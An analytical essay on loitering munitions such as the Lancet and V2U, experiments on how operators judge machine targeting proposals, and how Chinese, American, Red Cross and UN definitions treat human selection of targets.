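Markic's *Ukraine, the case of the LANCET loitering munition over Kyiv* (2026) reports that, after an attack on 16 March 2026, fragments of a Lancet were found near Kyiv's Independence Square, farther from Russian-held territory than the drone should be able to fly. Oleksii Hetman, a retired Ukrainian major, attributed the flight to a guidance system that needs no control signal. According to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, drones of this kind search for targets using stored images.

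The fragments don't show whether the stored image was of one particular building, which would mean a person chose the object before launch, or of a type of vehicle, which would make this class assignment. The distance is weak evidence of autonomy. CSIS describes a Ukrainian drone, the Lyutyi, that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia. One of its operators spoke of a target more than 1,250 kilometres away, but the final approach is still mainly manual.

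### Weapons with more than one mode

The Lancet's maker also produces the KUB, a munition for stationary targets, which Russia has used in Ukraine since 2022. News reports often credit the KUB with recognising targets in real time. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a fact sheet that describes a recognition system the company was developing but doesn't mention the KUB.

Bode and Watts found a description of two ways to aim the munition. The operator can enter coordinates or load an image for the munition to look for. An operator who enters coordinates selects a place and whatever is there. With an image, who selects the target depends on whether the image shows one particular object or a type of object, and on whether a person checks the match before the munition dives. Bode and Watts could not establish whether anyone makes that check.

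The Israeli Harop raised similar doubts in the fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. In April 2016 one reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven of them. A magazine later asked whether they were the first people killed by a killer robot. The Harop can home in on radar signals, but a bus doesn't emit any, so an operator probably picked it out on the video, which fits the maker's description of the weapon. In 2020 Azerbaijan reportedly flew old biplanes towards Armenian air defences as bait, and Harops homed in on the radars that tracked them. If that account is correct, the 2020 attacks were closer to class assignment than the bus strike was, although they used the same model of weapon.

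Azerbaijan also bought the SkyStriker, made by Elbit, another Israeli company. Elbit calls the drone "fully autonomous" and adds that it strikes targets designated by an operator, who can abort up to two seconds before impact. These claims are consistent because the drone does the flying and homing and a person selects the target.

### The V2U and its parts

Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) makes the much stronger claim that a Russian munition, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself. HUR called this the drone's key feature in a statement quoted by Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Stepanenko relays reports that the V2U needs no operator to authorise the final strike. If both accounts are right, the V2U works by class assignment.

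Russia's first known use of the V2U was in February 2025. By mid-May it was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has examined wrecks. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays Beskrestnov's account of an attack by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk. The drones formed a circle and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a nearby market. Beskrestnov thought the drones had detected these targets and selected them for attack.

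Long War Journal offers two explanations if that is true. The software may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, since soldiers on both sides use them. A third possibility is that a person chose some or all of the targets, since a pilot can fly the V2U by hand over a mobile-network link, and the dives would have looked the same to an observer on the ground.

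The wrecks do not show whether the V2U can recognise targets by itself. HUR found a good camera and a powerful computer, which a drone needs to recognise targets, but HUR also thinks the V2U navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures, which requires a camera and a computer too. Calibre Defence notes that the drone could identify and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its makers trained the software well, but nobody outside Russia can check that from the hardware. HUR has better access to the wrecks than anyone else, but it is a party to the war and wants to stop the supply of foreign parts.

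Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that most of the drone's components are Chinese, and Long War Journal lists the motor, batteries, data storage and a laser sensor among them. The computer combines a board from the Chinese company Leetop with a Jetson Orin processing module from the American company Nvidia. Hubina and Militarnyi identify the board as the A203, while Long War Journal and Tom's Hardware identify it as the A603. They agree on the companies, but most of this reporting is based on HUR's inspection and is not independent confirmation.

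The board holds the processing module and connects it to power, cameras and other devices, but it does not determine what counts as a target. Somebody also had to collect and label pictures, train a network, set a threshold and write the rule for choosing between several vehicles. None of these reports attributes that work to Leetop or anyone else in China.

The same applies to the American parts. A Lancet shot down by early 2023 contained Nvidia chips, according to the Kyiv Independent, and nobody takes this as evidence that Nvidia supplied its targeting. Nvidia says that Jetson modules are not designed for military purposes. Quantum Systems, which makes reconnaissance drones for Ukraine, also uses the Jetson Orin, and told CSIS that it leaves final decisions to people. The same module can therefore be used in a drone that shows pictures to an operator or in one that picks its own targets.

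Supplying the board still matters, because a drone that loses its link can't recognise anything without an onboard computer. A Chinese export may therefore make recognition possible. But the V2U, a Russian weapon with Chinese electronics, doesn't indicate how well Chinese recognition software works or who selects the target on a Chinese munition.

### What China can learn from it

China is studying the war's drone tactics more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026), but there are limits to what it can learn from a war it is not fighting. Few of Chinese military observers' conclusions about recognition and terminal homing are public. The clearest sign of the war's influence is that the Beijing Institute of Technology team trained its detector for tanks and soldiers partly on footage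 from Ukraine.

Such footage shows real smoke and camouflage, but it is selective in the same way as the Lancet videos. People are more likely to post footage of a drone finding a tank than of one circling over empty fields or diving at a tractor. A detector trained on these clips is therefore trained on many clear targets and few of the ordinary vehicles it should ignore, so its test scores may overstate how well it works on a road.

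Ukrainian companies can collect images from their own combat flights and retrain their software when the enemy changes its decoys. CSIS warns that countries without such combat data will have to prepare their training data long in advance. This warning applies to China unless Russia shares its recordings.

The CETC engineers want munitions that keep working under jamming, and Ukrainian use of terminal homing meets only part of that need. A drone can already keep following an object its pilot has marked, provided the link lasts until lock-on. This doesn't help a swarm that loses contact before anyone has seen a target. The main combat example for that situation is the V2U, and there is no public count of its successes and mistakes.

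## Experiments on people who approve machine proposals

Human approval improves the software's choice of target only if the operator is more likely to accept a correct proposal than a wrong one. An operator who accepts every proposal doesn't change the choice, and one who rejects half of them at random leaves the same share of mistakes among the remaining strikes. Researchers can measure how well people distinguish correct proposals from wrong ones by giving them machine advice, making some of it wrong and recording how they respond.

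### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China. The Chinese and Russian samples represented only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some with features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

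Respondents changed 23% of their answers. Some of these changes were from wrong to right, so the figure is not an error rate. With AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Switching was about 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds. The main analysis pools all nine countries, so it does not show whether Chinese respondents behaved differently.

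The participants were also poor at telling the aircraft apart, which gave them good reason to take advice. During practice, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5.

Future army officers did better in the same experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

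In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. These figures exclude people who were already wrong and whose mistake the AI confirmed.

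Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would count as rejecting the advice.

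### Advice that people could not check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes in which participants followed bad advice much more often. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without a symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

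When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after it. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67.3%, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told them it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, since a machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

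Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to model real military procedure. Their task was unusual because the picture on the screen contained no evidence either way. An operator who sees only a close-up of one of the three canvas-covered trucks similarly has little evidence beyond the machine's proposal.

The results were very different when participants could see the evidence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Labels imitating the output of AI vision software were correct, wrong or absent.

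The labels had no statistically significant effect. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one set of clips, correct labels could have lowered the odds of a right decision by a third or raised them by half, given the margin of error.

### Reluctance to strike on a machine's word

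For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real military targeting system. They tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

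This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. But a general reluctance to approve strikes would block correct proposals along with wrong ones. The comparison between human and machine sources does not measure how well participants told correct proposals from wrong ones. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

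### Seconds, pixels and proposals per minute

A Chinese experiment resembled the task of approving vehicles on a screen. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed 36 students at Tsinghua University grey pictures of vehicles, each in a red box to imitate a drone's view. The students pressed one key for passenger vehicles and another for engineering or military vehicles. They first worked alone and then with software that had labelled every picture "passenger vehicle". They knew whether the software was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

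The students' accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6% in every condition, but they took 32.8 seconds for 30 pictures without help and 27.1 seconds with the most reliable software. Xu and colleagues infer that students became faster but no more accurate because they tended either to rely on the label or to ignore it. *The effects of system reliability and task uncertainty* (2015) reports a similar pattern in a drone task, where reliability changed the time people spent on each image but not their accuracy.

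The overall accuracy does not show how many wrong labels the students caught. At 90% reliability, about 3 labels in 30 were wrong, and students made about one error per 30 pictures. They caught about two-thirds of the wrong labels if their errors all came from accepting wrong labels, and all of them if their errors were all slips on correctly labelled pictures.

The students judged about 55 to 66 pictures a minute, depending on the condition, but the pictures were mostly easy. A distant truck in smoke takes longer to judge. *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* (2024) describes a trade-off for drone operators. Flying lower makes a target look bigger but leaves it on the screen for less time. If the camera covers 500 metres of ground along the flight path, a parked truck stays in view for 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. At half the height, the truck looks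 twice as long but stays in view for only 9 seconds. People in the experiment did best at low altitudes and low speeds, though they performed reasonably well with every combination tested.

Lower resolution appears to have worsened cadets' decisions in the Australian experiment. In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If Dobos and colleagues used a standard logit model, their coefficients imply that at the higher resolution, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time for the rifle but only 29% for the camera. At the lower resolution, the figures were 82% and 14%. Most of the errors would therefore have been shots at people holding a camera.

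An operator who takes 10 seconds over each proposal can judge six a minute, and any others have to wait. A truck at 36 kilometres an hour travels 100 metres in 10 seconds, so a queued proposal may show an outdated scene.

Heavy workload and time pressure also impair operators. In *Experiment research on situation awareness of the operators for unmanned aerial vehicle*, Yi, Song and colleagues (2006) tested 30 Chinese servicemen in ten teams on a drone simulator. The servicemen understood less of the situation as their workload rose. In *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload*, Liu et al. (2017) cite earlier research in which time pressure lowered performance, particularly in stressful tasks such as finding targets. None of the experiments described here both varied the number of proposals per minute and counted the wrong ones people accepted, so they don't support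 a particular safe limit.

Even the time operators take in war is disputed. A reader on Schneier on Security quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that relays reports of Israeli operators taking as little as 20 seconds to approve some targets proposed by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, the important human decision was where to set the confidence threshold, which does not select a particular target.

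### How approval goes wrong

People tend to defer when they think the machine is better at the task than they are. Holbrook and colleagues' online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who gave in to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer than those who resisted.

A better machine can increase over-reliance, even among experts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more errors of over-reliance with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007), Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert analysts of radar images. When the recognition software was more reliable, the experts found more of the real targets but also reported more false ones.

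The opposite error is to ignore good advice after seeing the machine fail. Engineers often set recognition software to report anything doubtful so that it misses few targets. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of mine detection with sonar, that the resulting false alarms may reduce operators' trust in the software and reliance on it. Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University found that automation failures lowered drone operators' trust and performance and increased their workload, though the task was not target identification (*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance*, 2025). On the mainly civilian road in the earlier example, about half of the software's reports were wrong, so an operator would see many failures.

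Both errors have contributed to deaths. According to Horowitz and Kahn, faults in the identification system of American Patriot missiles and a habit of leaving them on automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

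Operators may also lose the ability to judge pictures without help, though the evidence for this is thinner. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people who solved problems with AI were more confident in their ability to check its output than their results justified. But overconfidence is not a loss of skill, and the tasks did not involve recognising targets. The Tsinghua students did their unaided round first, so their results can't show whether relying on software made them worse. To find out, researchers would have to test operators without the software before they start using it and again after several months of use.

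### Whether training and better screens help

Kahn and colleagues argue that military education can reduce over-reliance. Their cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Experienced fighter pilots were similarly discerning in a simulation with four drones, where one unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*.

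This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. The academy selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the civilians had taken it three years earlier. An operator's sensitivity to a machine's reputation is useful only if the reputation is deserved, and Chinese makers rarely publish the error rates an operator would need to judge that.

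The design of the screen also matters, and adding a confidence score does not clearly improve it. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which studied breast cancer diagnosis, a low displayed score made users slower and less likely to agree with the AI, as designers would want. A high score slightly raised trust but slightly lowered performance. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose between plans for unmanned vehicles with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. Explaining how the software had reached its advice helped them, but showing its confidence did not.

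The most useful result for designing a weapon's screen may come from experiments on fact-checking text. In ten experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people did not rely too much on the assistant when it showed only search results and evidence, but they did when it added a verdict and a confidence score. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's two best answers did not solve the problem. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right. On questions the AI had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

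If these results apply to target recognition, the screen should show all three trucks without a score or a recommendation, and the operator should choose which one to attack. Better screens can therefore give the operator more of a real choice, partly by replacing approval with object designation.

### From volunteers to soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that there was no reason to expect the public and military personnel to differ on the aircraft task. Their later experiment with Kahn's West Point cadets found a difference of about half. Survey results therefore probably overstate how often trained soldiers would accept wrong advice on a picture they can check. But soldiers in combat may be tired or under fire, and those conditions are hard to test. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of military sonar operators,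 reports that the researchers had too little time with the operators to test them tired both with and without the cuing software.

In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas an operator approving a munition's proposal usually sees the box first and may never form an independent opinion. The operator may also never find out what was in a destroyed truck, while participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on AI confidence scores, learned after every judgement whether they had been right.

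The Tsinghua participants were students, the servicemen in the 2006 study were not judging a machine's proposals, and neither group used the control station of a Chinese munition. The results therefore suggest what errors Chinese operators might make, but not how often they would make them.

The tasks also test only part of target selection. Participants judged whether an aircraft was hostile, a person was a threat or a vehicle carried passengers, but they did not have to choose between several similar objects of the right type.

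## Whether existing definitions would count the human as selecting

Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition over a two-kilometre stretch of road to attack a "command vehicle". Two are there, 200 metres apart, and the software attacks the nearer one. The operator watches live video throughout and can call off the attack. This is class assignment, so the software chose the object. If the operator had decided on the farther vehicle, the munition would still have hit the nearer one.

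Official definitions give different answers about this munition. China's criteria depend largely on whether a person can stop the weapon, while the American and Red Cross definitions depend on who or what selects the target.

### The command vehicle under three definitions

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) went to a United Nations expert group in Geneva. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

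- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- Nobody intervenes in or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The command-vehicle munition has only the first characteristic, if its software does not change in flight. China proposes banning weapons with "all of the five characteristics", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* also treats the five as a package. Even if it could not be called off, the munition would stay out of the unacceptable category, because it attacks one kind of target and does not learn. China leaves the list open to additions, but requiring more characteristics would only shrink the category.

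According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China proposed the same five features in 2018 as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general. The munition would not be an autonomous weapon under that definition, but it can be an acceptable one under the 2022 version.

The American definition is much wider. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. The command-vehicle munition is therefore autonomous under this definition, even though its operator can break off the attack. Weapons classed as autonomous are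 not automatically banned, but they may face an additional review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make those reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers.

The munition might avoid the label if it fits the directive's semi-autonomous category, which covers weapons that engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the Pentagon's explanation of such a group as a "discrete group of potential targets" and describes the scope of that phrase as unclear. If the operator had seen the two command vehicles in a photograph and ordered an attack on that pair, the vehicles might count as a discrete group. "Any command vehicle on this road" is harder to fit into the category, since another one could arrive after launch.

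The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon itself triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target and may not know which one it will be. "Command vehicle", combined with the software's required confidence score, is such a profile, so the munition is also autonomous under this definition.

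### A lost link and the wrong truck

In the earlier convoy example, the operator marks the middle truck and the radio link fails four seconds before impact. The American directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the individual target. The weapon is not autonomous under the Red Cross definition either, because it follows one object that a person picked out rather than striking whatever matches a general description.

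Read literally, China's criteria put this munition in neither of the paper's two categories. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time", but nobody can suspend this one during the last four seconds. It is also far from meeting all five conditions for the unacceptable category.

Operators cannot stop many ordinary guided missiles in the last seconds of flight, so China may only mean that a person must be able to stop the weapon for most of its flight. Taken literally, however, the requirement can allow a munition that chooses between two command vehicles while its link works, yet rule out one that has lost its link and is following the truck its operator chose.

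Re-acquisition is difficult for all three. Suppose the operator marks the middle truck, trees hide the road, and the software locks onto the rear truck. If the designers meant the weapon to break off when it lost the truck, one could reasonably call this a tracking error by a semi-autonomous weapon, much as a missile can miss. If they programmed it to attack the best match it could find, it can engage an object that no operator selected, which puts it outside the semi-autonomous category. The Pentagon's 2012 policy addressed a related danger by requiring designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft would not select new targets by itself after losing communications.

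The Red Cross definition would probably cover the strike on the rear truck, because the weapon responded to a resemblance and the operator did not choose that truck. But the operator had chosen a target at the start, so the same weapon would begin outside the definition and become covered by it during a two-second gap in the trees.

| Arrangement | China's 2022 criteria | American directive | Red Cross definition |
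|---|---|---|---|
| Object designation, link lost in the dive | Neither category, read literally | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Approval required before each strike | Can be acceptable | Semi-autonomous, if accepting a proposal counts as selecting | Not autonomous |
| Veto only | Can be acceptable while the link works | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Class assignment, operator can abort | Can be acceptable | Autonomous | Autonomous |
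| Re-acquisition of the wrong truck after link loss | Neither category, read literally | Depends on what the designers intended | Probably autonomous |

These are readings of short texts, and a government lawyer might dispute several of them. The approval row is the most generous in treating the human as the one who selects. Because none of the definitions sets a minimum for what the operator must know about the object, they treat an operator who accepts a close-up of the lead truck, without knowing that there are two others, the same as one who compares all three.

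### A specific target or a specific group

On 4 September 2026, the expert group that received China's paper agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers. The description covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari, the Exeter law professor, quotes and criticises the text in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

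The word "combination" matters for swarms. If a scout drone finds a command vehicle, a computer in a truck ranks it and a second drone strikes it, the three machines may together be an autonomous weapon, even though none of them did every step. Sari warns that the wording could also cover equipment that only might contribute data, and that the combination could change from one attack to the next.

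The word "capable" matters for munitions with several modes. If a buyer can switch off the approval step, the weapon is capable of selecting a target even when a person selects it. Just Security describes the American test less strictly, as whether the weapon is both able and authorised to select. On that reading, the same munition could count as autonomous in one army and semi-autonomous in another.

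Delegates spent part of the final week on what a person must do for a weapon to fall outside the description. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the session of 31 August. The draft under discussion excluded a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Italy supported this clause, and Turkey insisted on keeping all of it. France explained that the description would still cover a weapon if people entered some features of the target in advance and the weapon then identified targets itself.

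The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had deliberately written "specific group of targets" instead of "group of specific targets", because the second version would treat each member as an individual target. In the convoy example, if an officer orders an attack on "those three trucks" and the software picks one, people have determined a specific group, so the weapon would fall outside the draft description. But the officer did not determine whether the weapon hit a truck carrying shells or one carrying flour. "Group of specific targets" would at least have required someone to consider each truck, although the software could still have chosen which to hit first.

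South Africa wanted to add certainty by describing an autonomous weapon as one that can "positively identify" a target. The wording could have created less certainty, because a munition that often mistook tractors for tanks might not have met the description. Its maker could then have argued that rules for autonomous weapons did not apply to it.

The American delegate distinguished a target's characteristics, which its designer determines, from the criteria for engaging it, which the people who program the weapon set. For the munition on the road, those criteria would include how closely an object must resemble a command vehicle.

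### What governments agreed in November

On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the experts a mandate to work on rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says they are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. More than 100 states wanted new law, but all 128 parties have to agree. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028.

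This work can start from drafts that contain detailed ideas about human control, though states have not agreed on all of them. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, a weapon is still autonomous even if an operator has set its target parameters. States are to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon is not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

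The December draft also restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but that restriction was gone by the summer. The ICRC objected to the removal in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted the restriction restored in a stricter form and proposed a further ban on weapons whose target profile represents people. A munition that used the "soldier" class from the Beijing Institute of Technology's detector would fall under that ban, but one that used only the "tank" class would not, even though a strike on a tank usually kills its crew.

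In the last days of the September session, the chair also removed a paragraph because states could not agree on how binding its wording should be, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) for 3 September. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The December draft had included a rule against making or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which is clearly relevant to exported munitions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report understated the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

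States disputed even the term "human control". Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the United States rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Turkey wanted a sentence saying that control need not be constant or direct, and worried about weapons that need some autonomy to finish a mission when an enemy jams their communications. This request is modest for a munition that is already following a marked truck, but a munition that has not yet found a target would have to choose one itself to finish the mission.

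None of these drafts would forbid class assignment in general. A weapon for which a person determines the specific target falls outside the description, so the limits on area and target type apply only to weapons that select the target themselves.

### Chinese statements on human control

China's 2022 paper is the most detailed official Chinese text on the subject. It says that acceptable weapons "are always under human control", and it calls for training and for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle. It does not require a person to choose the individual object. The paper describes autonomy as helping a weapon carry out missions that people assign. It lists "decision" as one link in the killing chain, along with observation, orientation and action, and says that autonomy at certain links need not have indiscriminate effects. A munition ordered to "destroy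 a command vehicle" could choose between two such vehicles and still meet the paper's conditions, provided that someone could suspend it and it complied with the law.

Later statements have been more about procedure. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, calls the convention a crucial platform for recommendations on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September 2026 at which the Chinese delegate welcomed the expert group's report and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone, in a short statement that did not mention the human role. Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. China took a similar position in 2022, when it wrote that countries should choose their own measures for regulating acceptable weapons.

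In the military research literature, neither the 2023 guidance review by Yu Junting and colleagues nor the Academy of Military Sciences review by Miao and colleagues sets a rule about who must choose the target.

Engineers could therefore reduce the operator's involvement without breaking the official promise of human control, since a swarm could choose all its targets while an officer kept the power to stop it. However, the promise conflicts with the last aim that the engineer Zhang Wei described on state television, which is for mixed groups of machines to act without human control. Such a swarm would not be "always under human control" in any ordinary sense, but China's proposed ban would not cover it unless it also killed indiscriminately and learned by itself.

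### What the law asks about the object

The law of armed conflict does not define selection, but it does limit what may be attacked. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

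A recognition program can at best establish an object's nature. A tank is a military object by nature, regardless of who is driving it or where it is going, but a truck becomes a target through its use, such as carrying shells. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same in both uses, so a detector would give it the same label.

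"Command vehicle" is a better class than "truck", but it also does not establish that a particular vehicle may lawfully be attacked. The label on the screen would be the same for a military ambulance, which is protected and often built on the same chassis. It would also be the same if the vehicle belonged to the attacker's own side, if its crew were surrendering, or if it had driven into a hospital yard since the launch. In the hospital yard, the vehicle could still be a military target, but the attackers would have to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military advantage.

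The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The operator who marked the middle truck verified the target before lock-on and loses only the power to cancel when the link is lost. When the munition is assigned a class of target and has no link, nobody has examined the particular vehicle and nobody can cancel the attack.

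The meaning of "feasible" is debatable. The law accepts that a soldier under fire can check less than a planner with a week to spare. But an army that buys a munition without a video link has itself limited what its operators can check, so it cannot simply treat the lack of video as a circumstance of war.

### Control through area, time and target type

The best argument for class assignment is that people can exercise lawful control before launch by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may act. Armies already use artillery in a similar way, since a commander who shells a defended hill does not pick out each trench and vehicle the shells will hit. If a munition attacks only tanks and spends ten minutes searching a road that only the enemy's army uses, its user may know enough to foresee the effects and judge them lawful.

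Tight limits on search time, target type and number of attacks reduce mistakes. Suppose a civilian vehicle passes every 30 seconds and no real target appears. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and independent errors, the chance that the software misidentifies at least one civilian vehicle as a target is about 40% after 5 minutes and 95% after half an hour. If a more distinctive target type lowers the false-alarm rate to 1%, those chances drop to about 10% and 45%. A limit of one attack would prevent a second mistaken attack but not the first.

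The ICRC accepts part of this reasoning and wants to limit autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, because these are significantly less likely to be civilian when struck. It does not accept that the same limits would make weapons aimed at people safe, since a wounded or surrendering soldier can look much like one who is still fighting.

The reply is that such limits control the risk of an attack but provide no information about the object. The commander who shells the hill has identified it as the military objective, whereas the operator who draws a line around two kilometres of public road is relying on the munition to find an objective there. On Sari's reading of the law, the duty to verify applies to that particular object, so choosing the area carefully cannot replace verification. The counterargument is that the law requires only what is feasible, and that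 a reliable sensor may check an object better than a frightened soldier. That could justify the strike, but the person who set the limits would still not have chosen what it hit.

Limits on area and time settle more of the legal question for some types of target than for others. If the type itself makes an object military, as with tanks, a person who sets a narrow area and a short time has answered much of the question in advance. With the three trucks, no limit on area or time would identify the middle one as the truck carrying the shells. The Red Cross rule would bar an autonomous munition from attacking any of the three, so an operator who wanted to destroy the shells would have to mark the middle truck.
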